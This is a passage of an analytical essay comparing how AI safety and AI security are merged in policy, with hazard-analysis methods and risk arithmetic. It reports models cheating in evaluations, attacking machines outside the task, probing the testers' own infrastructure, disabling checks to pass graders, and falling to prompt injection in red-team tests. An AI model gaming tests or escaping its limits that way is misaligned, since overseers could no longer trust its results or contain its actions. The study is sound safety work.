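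Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. Most of the letter is about crime, national security and the institute's partners in government, but near the end he warns that risks might also come "from the models themselves".

The dangers Kyle listed first are mostly neither attacks on AI systems nor faulty objectives. A fraudster can use a chatbot to write convincing letters without making it malfunction. The British government had just used "security" mainly to mean protecting people from other people who have AI. The experts in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* used "AI security" to mean protecting models against outside threats such as hacks and poisoned training data. Axios reported that they all agreed on this meaning and disagreed only about "AI safety", but the government's usage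 meant that "security" was ambiguous too.

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". He said the center would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and look for backdoors in adversaries' AI, but he did not mention systems that pursue the wrong goal.

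Critics feared that both governments would neglect failures that nobody caused on purpose. The Center for AI Policy compared focusing only on misuse to worrying about who the pilot is while ignoring whether the aircraft is safe. Carvao (2025) saw the American change as a turn from long-term risks and public accountability towards speed and competition. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* presented it more favourably, as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Chris Sestito, who runs an AI security company, doubted that the names mattered, telling Axios that policy up to then had been "largely ineffective anyway".

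#### What the institutes did next

UK AISI kept studying models that pursue unintended goals. Within three months of the change, its alignment team published plans for research on AI systems that act harmfully outside human control. The institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists later studies of misalignment, of models that might sabotage safety research, and of a model that attempted an unsanctioned attack during the institute's tests.

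The July 2026 study in UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* is especially close to specification gaming. Models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system, within set rules. Every model sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted to. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked machines that weren't part of the task. A configuration mistake made one task impossible, and a model given that task ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own infrastructure. When the researchers asked the models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

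Some of this cheating does not reveal a faulty objective. Where the rules explicitly banned an action, the instructions were sound and the model violated them. The institute's researchers were still right to call training models not to cheat a "more fundamental fix" than catching them.

The American centre also continued its work, on a narrower question. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched the centre's old test records for agents that had exploited flaws in the scoring. In one internal test, agents were supposed to break into a server through a particular vulnerability, but some crashed the server instead, and the automatic grader counted this as success. Such cases made up at least 4.8% of the records for that test. On a well-known programming test, agents switched off the checks that their code would have failed in at least 0.2% of the records.

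This is a pure case of specification gaming, because the grader was the stated objective and the agents satisfied it. In its fuller account of the work, NIST tells evaluators that scoring functions must capture what the evaluators intend. But the purpose of the work was to measure abilities accurately, which an agency could do very well without asking whether a deployed agent has the right goal.

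The worst fears about the institutes' new names have not come true, at least for research. It is harder to know whether the institutes would have done more under their old names. The renaming can't have caused the problem, because Directive 3000.09 already left faulty objectives out of its list of causes of failure in 2012.

The American case helps separate the effect of habit from that of institutions. Hamin and Edelman also worked with Riggs on the summary of the comments that NIST received. People at the centre therefore understood faulty objectives well, yet the request covered them only as threats to confidentiality, integrity or availability. This suggests that the centre's security remit shaped the request more than its staff's training did, though Hamin and Edelman may have had no say in the wording. In Britain, an institute with "security" in its name hired machine-learning researchers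 from leading AI companies and kept studying misalignment, so its staff seem to have mattered more than its name.

### Concept creep

The term "AI safety" may also have become too broad to distinguish different problems. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) borrow the psychologist Nick Haslam's observation that concepts of harm tend to expand. In the 1970s, psychologists used "bullying" for repeated, intentional aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. The word later spread "vertically" to milder cases, such as a single unintentional act between equals, and "horizontally" to new kinds, such as shunning a colleague at work.

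Fearnley and Habli start from the usual definition in safety engineering, that a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. They argue that AI has stretched this definition horizontally to other kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and vertically to milder harms to mental wellbeing. They attribute the change partly to the technology, since a system that talks to millions of people can cause harms that a power station can't.

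They see both benefits and costs in the expansion, and don't judge whether it is progress overall. Research on other concepts suggests that widening a concept helps people recognise suffering they had overlooked, but can also trivialise the worst cases by grouping them with mild ones. An engineer with a wide idea of safety may be quicker to notice that a hiring tool discriminates, but she may also have more concerns and less time for each.

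Concept creep has a serious gap as an explanation of the merging. Fearnley and Habli describe new kinds of harm, whereas attacks and faulty objectives are different causes of harm. The engineering definition they start from never distinguished causes. Unpatched servers are unsafe whether the cause is an outsider or the uptime objective, so the concept could cover both without expanding.

Creep may have contributed indirectly, through the renaming. The Center for AI Policy observed that some people had come to associate "AI safety" with emotional harm, a highly partisan subject in the United States. Politicians who wanted to avoid that argument had a reason to prefer "security", and Kyle's exclusion of bias and free speech fits this account. The meaning of "security" then began to expand too. NIST extends the word horizontally to failures without an attacker when it counts specification gaming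 as a security risk.

### Is an enemy easier to fund?

Governments may merge the two problems, or leave out faulty objectives, because enemies attract money and attention. A minister can more easily promise to protect the public from criminals than make a speech about a badly worded objective.

Some of the language fits this explanation. Kyle promised to protect citizens from people who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life". Lutnick emphasised adversaries. Even Britain's alignment research programme describes its aims in terms of a common danger. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists two goals, first to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten "our collective security", and second to design systems that don't attempt such actions.

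The funding fits this explanation less well. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the programme had £27 million for alignment by February 2026. It had received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and awarded 60 grants of up to £1 million each. The first grant fund created under the institute's new name offered up to £200,000 per project for protecting critical industries, preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*.

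The deputy prime minister, David Lammy, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also championed the subject in public, announcing the extra alignment money at a summit in India. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* explains alignment as "making sure AI acts as intended" and connects it with public trust, better services and jobs. Evidently a politician can make the case for research on objectives without invoking an enemy, by promising that people will be able to rely on the technology.

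These figures don't refute the hypothesis. The £27 million includes £5.6 million from OpenAI and contributions from other companies, charities and governments, so it doesn't measure what British ministers would spend. The size of the largest grant is also a poor guide to a fund's total budget. The programme's future is uncertain too. In February 2026 the institute said applications for another round would open that summer, but a later version of UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, while promising other academic grants. A better test would be to show officials two descriptions of the same damage, one with an attacker and one without, and ask them how much they would pay to prevent each.

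### Matching explanations to documents

The explanations predict different forms of merging. A single word for safety and security should lead to grouping, because drafters will tend to write one heading. Professional habit should lead to substitution, because people use the remedies they know. An agency's remit could lead to grouping when the agency stretches its framework to cover a new problem, and to omission when it leaves out whatever doesn't fit. Politics should mostly lead to omission.

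| Explanation | Predicted form | Example that fits | Example that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for safety and security | Grouping | China's governance framework | EU AI Act, Article 15 |
| Two senses of "robustness" | Omission of faulty objectives | Directive 3000.09 on "robust AI" | *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* |
| Professional habit | Substitution | Adversarial testing for specification gaming, in the six agencies' guidance | Advice on constrained objectives, in the same guidance |
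| Agencies' remits | Grouping or omission | NIST's request on AI agents | Practices for control incidents, by NIST, NSA and CISA |
| Concept creep | Grouping | None that is clear | Directive 3000.09, whose list of causes dates from 2012 |
| Political appeal | Omission of faulty objectives | Lutnick's statement | British alignment grants |

Most of these explanations do not fit the glossary in Directive 3000.09 well. If politics had shaped its list of causes, the list would probably contain only enemy actions, but it also includes coding errors and human error. The most likely reason for the gap is still that the 2023 drafters inherited an old list.

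Habit best explains why the six agencies advise using adversarial testing against specification gaming, although "adversarial" is ambiguous here too. Some engineers use the word for any determined attempt to make a system fail, whether or not they imagine an enemy. The agencies may have meant this wider sense and introduced it with the security examples they knew best.

The October 2026 practices for control incidents clearly separate attacks from an agent's own actions, which suggests that none of these causes is very hard to overcome. NSA and CISA worked on both those practices and the April guidance, and their language, remits and professional habits can't have changed much in the six months between them. The change probably had more to do with the summer's break-ins by companies' own models.

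## The case for analysing both together

None of these explanations justifies the merging, but there is a serious argument for it. It has four premises:

1. People harmed by an AI system care about the harm, whatever caused it.
2. The cause is often unknown when the harm comes to light.
3. Some controls, such as limited permissions and reversible actions, work against both attacks and faulty objectives.
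4. Separate safety and security teams leave gaps between them and make conflicting changes.

If all four are true, organisations have good reason to analyse attacks and faulty objectives together. Safety engineers already have a method for doing so.

### Starting from the loss

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, grew out of a theory of accidents by Nancy Leveson of MIT. Older methods mostly look for the part that broke, but the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes accidents in which nothing broke. One example is the Mars Polar Lander, which had sensors in its legs to detect landing. Unfolding the legs produced false signals, and the software switched off the engines 40 metres above the ground. Engineers had expected the false signals, but nobody had included them in the software's requirements.

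The method has four steps:

1. Analysts list the losses that the people involved would not accept. They then list the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to what, and what information comes back.
3. They go through the commands and ask when each would be unsafe. A command can be missing when needed, harmful when given, badly timed, or wrong in duration.
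4. They work backwards from each unsafe command to its possible causes.

Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, extended the method to attacks and called it STPA-Sec. They moved the focus from the threat to the structure that let the system become vulnerable. Steps two and three are the same for safety and security. In step four, Leveson and Thomas add a security question, which asks whether an adversary could have introduced the flaw and how.

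The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend both methods in their guidance on agents, and advise readers to address safety and security "concurrently". They also recommend CAST, a related method for investigating incidents. They recommend these methods because risks often emerge from interactions between an agent's components, which analysing one component at a time would miss. They give no worked example, but the server company's maintenance agent can serve as one.

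### The maintenance agent, step by step

The company would not accept the theft of its customers' data or a long interruption of service. One hazard is that servers run with well-known vulnerabilities, and another is that servers are down when customers need them.

In the control structure, the operators give the agent an objective and receive a report on uptime. The agent sends commands to the servers and reads their output. It also receives tickets, some of them from outsiders. Drawing this structure is enough to show that the operators get no report of which updates are missing. That gap let the damage continue for months in both versions of the story.

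The command to install a critical update can be unsafe in four ways.

| Type of unsafe command | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The agent has not installed the update after seven days | Vulnerable servers |
| Harmful when given | The agent installs an update that crashes the server | Servers down |
| Badly timed | The agent installs the update and reboots at the busiest hour | Servers down |
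| Wrong duration | The agent stops the installation halfway | Either |

Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to assume the worst case, so the company can't cross out the first row just because it has a safeguard against late updates.

In the fourth step, the analysts ask what could cause that first row. The handbook lists an inadequate control algorithm as one kind of cause. A control algorithm is the way a controller chooses its commands, which for an AI agent includes its objective.

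| Cause on the handbook's list | At the server company | Adversary? | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specified control algorithm is flawed | The operators told the agent to maximise uptime (version A) | No | Change the objective |
| The same, with the flaw introduced by an adversary | A hostile annotator taught the reward model to favour postponement | Yes | Remove the false comparisons and retrain |
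| Unsafe control input | Text planted in a ticket told the agent to skip updates (version B) | Yes | Stop tickets from changing update policy |
| Correct feedback, wrongly interpreted | The agent took "staged" to mean installed | No | Make the agent check that the update is active |

In this analysis, the attack and the specification failure are different causes of the same unsafe action. Other analysts might classify version B differently, for example under false beliefs, because the agent wrongly believes that update policy has changed. This difference would matter little as long as they recorded the planted ticket.

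Working backwards makes the uptime objective fairly easy to find. Someone who asks why an agent would leave a server unpatched will probably soon think of reboots, but someone who starts by listing attackers may never think of them. The diagram also includes the operators, whose own command to "maximise uptime" can be unsafe in the same four ways.

### The harm and its cause

The first premise is true at the time of the harm. If an intruder steals a customer's data, the customer gains nothing from learning whether a planted ticket or a bad objective left the server open. But a customer deciding whether to stay wants to know that it won't happen again, which depends on the cause. The premise therefore supports starting the analysis with the harm, as STPA does, but not leaving out the cause.

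People can also agree on a list of harms and still disagree about which matter most. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, ran an exercise about a swarm of drones guarding a base. The defending and attacking teams listed the same four losses. The defenders ranked loss of life first and loss of sensitive information last, while the attackers ranked sensitive information first.

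The second premise fits the auditor's list of missing updates, which looks the same in both versions. It can also fit real break-ins. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised part of another company's systems while trying to influence their own test scores. That motive would have been hard to infer from the break-in alone.

Until it knows the cause, the server company should take the steps that help in either case: suspend the agent, install the updates by hand, and save the tickets, logs and instructions as evidence. This is a reason to use the same first response for attacks and faulty objectives. It is a weaker reason to combine them in rules about design or purchasing, because designers can consider each possible cause before anything goes wrong.

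### How far shared controls go

In a strong statement of the third premise, Walsh and colleagues write that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in whether someone intends harm, so fixing a flaw may prevent both.

This is partly right for the servers. Both versions depend on the same flaw: nobody except the agent checks whether updates get installed. An independent check would limit the damage in both but, like least privilege, would not remove either cause. An agent that maximises uptime might still refuse a reboot that a technician needs for a repair, and one that obeys tickets might still send someone a password.

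*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of a control that works whatever the cause. It applies an adapted form of STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. In the example, a user adds a private medical appointment at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. No attacker is involved, though an attack could cause the same leak.

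Doshi and colleagues derive two rules from their analysis. Emails must leave out anything private from the recipient, and the agent must email each attendee after every change to an event. They propose that software outside the agent should check each action before it happens, so that safety doesn't depend on the agent's compliance.

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in a formal model, using a program that searched every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the rules still let the agent reschedule meetings and notify people. The result is preliminary, since they had not yet built the enforcement software for real agents, and its guarantees would depend on private data being labelled correctly.

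The second rule is more useful to the server company because it requires an action instead of forbidding one. Limiting an agent's permissions does less to stop it from skipping updates, but a separate program could install any critical update still missing after seven days.

Making actions reversible has limits too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. This is sensible for deleted files and altered settings, which the company can restore from a backup. The company can also install an update late, but it can't take back data that an intruder copied in the meantime.

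Doshi and colleagues restrict their approach to agents with narrow tasks, because it is hard to write precise requirements for an agent that can do almost anything. STPA has the same difficulty. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe command "provably complete", but this applies only to the commands in the diagram, and the maintenance agent can run commands that nobody listed. It might mark updates "not applicable" to avoid rebooting, for example, and the analysts will foresee this only if they thought to include marking updates among its commands.

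### Gaps between teams

Qi and colleagues supply some evidence for the fourth premise. American medical device makers already had to follow a framework for managing safety risks, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity. Congress made doing so a legal requirement in 2022.

This example supports naming both problems more than it supports merging them. A general duty to manage risk could have covered attacks from the start, but regulators found they had to mention attacks explicitly. Qi and colleagues also warn that conflating safety and security can leave one of them neglected. They searched a technical report on a Meta language model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, with none of those five uses in a discussion of AI security. Word counts are crude evidence, since a report can discuss attacks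 without using the word "security". Still, one team that handles both problems under one name could overlook the same things as two teams that never meet.

The evidence on conflicting changes is more favourable to joint analysis. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the rental cars could not drive off when the ferry arrived, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks came. An analyst who considered theft and ordinary journeys together might have noticed the problem.

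The server company could easily make a similar mistake. Suppose its security team orders the agent to install every update within a day, while its reliability team orders two weeks of testing first, because a bad update can crash the servers. The agent can't obey both. Analysts using STPA would see the conflict early because they list missing installations and harmful ones in the same table.

### When the measures themselves clash

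Some conflicts remain even if the teams talk to each other. Qi and colleagues point out that protecting against the worst case can reduce average performance. This is true of both adversarial training and randomised smoothing, which protects a classifier by combining its answers over many noisy copies of an input.

Qi and colleagues also cite research that found a trade-off between resisting attacks and handling natural changes in the data. A buyer who asks only for "robustness" could therefore get more of one kind and less of the other.

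Watermarks, which are hidden patterns that identify AI-generated content, help people recognise such content when nobody is trying to hide its origin. But a determined attacker may be able to remove them, for instance by rewording a text, and perfect detection may be impossible even in theory. According to Qi and colleagues, policymakers write laws that suit cases where nobody is hiding the origin and expect them to work against attackers as well.

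Openness can also conflict with security. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, want AI companies to disclose how much of their agents' activity they monitor and how quickly they act on alarms. Exact figures could help an attacker, so they recommend that companies publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence.

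If the server company lets many people change the agent's objective, someone will probably correct a bad objective sooner, but an intruder will also have more accounts to steal.

These clashes are a good reason for safety and security teams to work together, since someone has to decide how much safety to give up for security, or the reverse. They are also a reason to judge measures separately with and without an adversary, as Qi and colleagues advise.

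### Trials on AI systems

Researchers have begun to try these methods on AI systems, with mixed results. Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a coding agent inside an imaginary AI company, modelled on public documents from real ones. They found that an order to shut down the agent could be unsafe if it came too late, because approval took time or the alarm was delayed. Every part of the system may be working as designed when this happens, and testing the model alone would not reveal the problem.

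Carlucci and colleagues found problems that develop more slowly with a different method, which examines how ordinary variations in people's work add up. For example, exceptions to the agent's permissions may accumulate while human reviewers face more and more code. They did not estimate how likely any of these problems were, and they had no internal data to confirm that any of them occurs. They add that other analysts could reasonably produce a different list.

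In the drone exercise, the attacking team devised 21 attacks. The defenders, who used STPA-Sec, had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 were at least partly successful. The defenders also missed one hazard, that a drone might become uncontrollable. Walsh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate and prepare for attacks. That may be true, but no team used an ordinary threat model, so the exercise can't show whether STPA-Sec is better or worse than the usual approach.

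Both teams were thinking about attacks, so the exercise did not test whether defenders would notice a faulty objective. Carlucci and colleagues did not compare one joint analysis with two separate ones. Joint analysis could plausibly find more, but neither study tests this directly.

### What joint analysis supports

In a joint analysis, analysts don't have to distinguish attacks from faulty objectives until the fourth step, when they must record each cause. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of causes to help with this step. One entry is "outer misalignment", a common term for a faulty objective.

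Barrett and colleagues' table is less useful for attacks because it doesn't cover malevolent humans. It could also lead analysts to the wrong repair for a faulty objective. Barrett and colleagues treat the AI as something people control, not as a controller, so they classify the mismatch as a false belief held by the human controllers. An analyst who follows them might recommend monitoring the uptime agent more closely and never suggest rewriting its objective.

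Other joint schemes also distinguish between causes. *SAFE and Secure*, which presents another hazard analysis for both fields, separates an error's immediate effects from its cause. Cisco's single framework for security and safety gives reward hacking its own category. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses "agentic security" in its *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) to cover both attacks on agents and accidental harm from misaligned ones, but names the two separately.

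The argument for joint treatment therefore supports grouping. It does not support substitution, because filtering tickets fixes only one row of the table of causes, or omission, because an analyst who leaves out a row has not finished the fourth step.

Finishing that step takes time and skill. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and notes that engineers mainly use it for safety-critical systems such as aircraft. According to *SAMD* (2026), a study of medical devices, existing tools for the security version of STPA rely heavily on what their users know about vulnerabilities.

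Some analysts now use language models to save work. Carlucci and colleagues had one propose the causes of each unsafe command, but warn that this can skew which causes people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) argues that such tools need a hazard analysis of their own. A company short of time may be tempted to stop after the third step, which would leave it with a list of unsafe actions but no record of which ones its own objective could cause.

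## What merging does to risk estimates

The server company can't estimate how likely each unsafe action is from a list of those actions alone. It also has to consider the causes, because random faults, attacks and faulty objectives require different calculations. The figures for the company below are illustrative.

### What clean tests show

Suppose the company tests its agent on 3,000 jobs chosen at random from its ordinary work, and the agent gets every one right. Its failure rate p may still be above zero. The chance of 3,000 successes in a row is (1 − p)^3000, which is 5% when p is about 0.1%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the agent fails on no more than about one job in 1,000. (A shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean tests.)

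This bound suits accidents such as the misread "staged". Qi and colleagues note that estimates of accidental failures are reasonably accurate with enough data, though rare events can still surprise people.

The tests have to resemble the agent's real jobs, which is hard to arrange if a model can recognise a test. Anthropic runs an automated audit of how each Claude model behaves in simulated scenarios. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that readings of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts. The share for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, was 32%. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour, so it is unclear whether such tests make a model look better or worse than it is.

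### Attackers retry and choose

An attacker who fails can try again. Suppose each planted ticket has a 1% chance of diverting the agent, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n tickets works is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 63% for 100 tickets and 95% for 300. An attacker who plants ten tickets a day will probably succeed within a month, even though a 1% chance might look reassuring in a risk assessment.

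Attackers can also choose their inputs. Qi and colleagues point out that a fault that chance would trigger once in a million times may work every time for an attacker who controls the trigger. Suppose the agent misbehaves only when a ticket contains a string of characters that no customer would type. The company's 3,000 clean tests are then unsurprising, and the 0.1% bound is true of ordinary tickets, but an attacker who knows the string succeeds on the first attempt. Qi and colleagues therefore say that past data are a poor basis for estimating the probability of security failures.

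The company can reduce an attacker's chance of success by watching for failed attempts. If each failed ticket has a 2% chance of getting the attacker permanently blocked, his overall chance of success drops to about one in three, however many tickets he is willing to write. A faulty objective gives no such warning, because it can do damage without anyone making repeated attempts.

### Copies with the same objective

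Suppose the company runs 100 copies of the agent, and each has a 0.1% chance of failing in a given month. If the faults are independent, the average number of failures is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 a month. Suppose instead that all the copies share a flaw in their objective, and that an event with a 0.1% chance each month would trigger it in every copy. The average is still 0.1, but either all 100 copies fail together or none do.

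| | Independent faults | One shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a month | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that any agent fails | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Chance that more than two fail | 0.015% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1 in 10^300 | 0.1% |

For n agents with failure probability p, the variance of the number of failures is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between any two agents' failures. Independent faults have ρ = 0 and a shared trigger has ρ = 1, so the shared trigger makes the variance 100 times as large. A correlation of only 0.1 would make it about 11 times as large.

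If any one of three agents can install a critical update, the company goes without it only when all three fail. If each agent fails one time in a thousand, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion when their faults are independent. It could be one in a thousand when they share an objective, because a fault in that objective could make them all fail together.

An attack can also hit every copy of a model at once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the kind of report developers publish with new models, describes an attacker who sends an email with hidden instructions to a thousand inboxes. The email compromises every agent that follows the instructions while summarising the inbox. But the attacker still has to deliver the email, which a filter might stop, whereas a faulty objective is already in every copy.

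A monthly rate is an odd way to describe version A, because the agent skips every update that needs a reboot. The uncertainty is about whether the operators have made such a mistake. A single test with a pending update would probably reveal it, but 3,000 tests without one would not.

Improving the agent can also increase the risk, because the true score can fall as optimisation continues. With invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.1 in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's formula, R(d) = d(α − βd), the true score is 0.9 at d = 1, peaks at 2.5 at d = 5, and falls back to 0.9 at d = 9. A company that measured its agent's performance at d = 5 would be wrong to assume that further training would help, as it often does with random faults.

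### Injection tests on four Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) compares four models' resistance to prompt injection in several settings. For coding and computer use (operating a computer through its graphical interface), the attacks came from Shade, a tool from the security firm Gray Swan that learns from its attempts. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. The browsing attacks came from professional red-teamers, with ten attempts in each of 129 environments. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against models with extended thinking and no extra safeguards.

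| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |

A model's resistance to attacks in one setting doesn't reliably predict its resistance in another. Mythos 5 did about as well as Opus 5 in coding but almost as badly as Opus 4.8 in browsing.

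The attempts were also not independent. With the same 0.31% chance of success on every attempt against Sonnet 5 in coding, 200 attempts per scenario would have broken about 18 of the 40, but Shade broke seven. Its successes were concentrated in a few weak scenarios, so the formula for independent attempts overstates the danger in most scenarios and understates it in those few.

### Does resistance to injection go with less cheating?

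The same four models' behaviour in Anthropic's audit doesn't closely match their resistance to injection. Opus 5 had the best overall alignment scores of the four, but Sonnet 5 resisted attacks better in two of the three settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than that of previous Sonnet models. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it had the best result of any model to that point on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, but its behaviour in other tests was only roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's.

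The audit is a rough stand-in for specification gaming because it also covers deception, cooperation with misuse and much else. Tests with impossible tasks come closer. The model gets a task that it can't complete honestly, and testers count how often it cheats. Some runs include a prompt that tells the model not to. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's system cards, and All Things How, a technology site, give these results:

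| Model | Setting | Cheated | Cheated despite the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Coding | 45% | 12.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Computer use | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The coding rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test with as few as 40 runs. With 40 runs, the gap between 45% and 37.5% would be only three runs and could easily be chance. The fall from 45% to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 is more convincing.

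Opus 4.6 offers the clearest pair of measurements. In coding, no injection succeeded against it in 200 attempts, as VentureBeat reported from its system card, yet it cheated on 45% of the impossible tasks. In computer use, it cheated about half as often, but a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. A good result on one test can therefore accompany a bad result on the other, although the injection scenarios and the impossible tasks were different, so the results don't show that resisting injections makes the model cheat more.

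The September card also seems to show a newer model that cheats less and is easier to attack. Mythos 5.1 cheated in training at or near the lowest rate of any recent model, and it was much less likely than Opus 5 to use leaked answers in coding tasks without telling the user. Fable 5.1 is the same model with stricter safeguards, and in coding, 9.26% of Shade's attack attempts against it succeeded, compared with 2.68% against Opus 5.

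That reading is mistaken, because the injection rate mostly describes Opus 4.8, while the cheating rate describes Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 has a classifier that passes requests suspected of cybersecurity misuse to the older Opus 4.8. In the coding test, 95% of the requests that received a valid response went to Opus 4.8, where 9.77% of the attacks succeeded. None succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

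Both kinds of result improved with Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that it also had the best audit scores of any model so far and was much less likely than recent models to act outside the limits it was given.

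These results don't support using a model's resistance to injection to judge how much it games its objective. They come from a handful of related models made by one company, which is too few to estimate a correlation. Adding other companies' models would help only if all the models were given the same tests. The system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI that VentureBeat compared report different evidence on reward hacking. One uses impossible tasks, another cites tests by the evaluator METR, and a third gives a rate of about 1% of tasks.

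### Whether a remedy for one helps the other

A developer can train an agent to resist injections by giving it tasks that contain planted instructions and rewarding it for ignoring them. There is little reason to expect this adversarial training to reduce specification gaming, since it would leave the uptime agent's instructions unchanged.

Neither Qi and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues test how adversarial training affects gaming. Lin and colleagues warn that it can reduce fairness as well as accuracy, so a company that used it against the wrong problem might make its model less fair and less accurate without any benefit.

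Comparing released models can't show whether training against injections also reduces cheating. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the success rate of coding attacks fell from 7.03% to 0.56% and the audit scores improved, but the two models differ in many other ways. A direct test would be to train one of two identical copies of a model against injections, then compare how often each copy cheats on the same impossible tasks. Researchers would need about 370 runs with each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in cheating from 45% to 35%.

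Adversarial training could plausibly reduce gaming if the adversary looked for loopholes in the objective and the developer then stopped rewarding their use, but that would be repairing the objective.

Anthropic had to make such a repair while training Mythos 5.1. Some computer-use tasks had unintentionally rewarded the model for guessing login details, and it began guessing them in other computer-use tasks too. The company audited all its training tasks of this kind and removed the faulty ones from later runs. Defences against intruders would not have corrected the reward, though someone who saw only the guessed passwords might have suspected an intruder.

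Safeguards that inspect an agent's inputs have a similarly narrow effect. Anthropic's injection probes check an agent's tool results for text that looks like a planted instruction. They cut the success rate of coding attacks on Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 2.05%, but they would not catch a bad instruction from the operators. Anthropic's "auto mode" adds a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions. That classifier could catch some gaming, such as an agent deleting complaints to improve its score, though probably not the uptime agent's skipped updates.

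A safeguard against one problem can also make another worse. Fable 5.1's misuse classifier made coding attacks more likely to succeed because it sent so many requests to an older model. Anthropic found that this also made the deployed system slightly less aligned than the new model alone, because the older models answered some requests that the new one would have refused. A risk assessment that simply counted the classifier as one more safeguard would have missed both effects.

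### What one robustness score hides

A buyer who wants a single figure for how well Opus 5 resists prompt injection will find several in the July and September cards. The benchmark figures give the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

| Test of Opus 5 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 28 scenarios, July | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios, September | 4.8% |
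| Browsing with auto mode, ten attempts each, July | None, in 129 environments |
| Coding, older version of Shade, July | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, older version of Shade, September | 2.68% of attempts, 27 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade, September | 90.93% of attempts, all 40 scenarios |

All six results are for the same model with extended thinking. The rise from 0.56% to 2.68% probably has little to do with Opus 5 itself. In the September test, the misuse classifier could route requests to Opus 4.8, which answered 57% of them. Gray Swan trained the attacker in the stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks.

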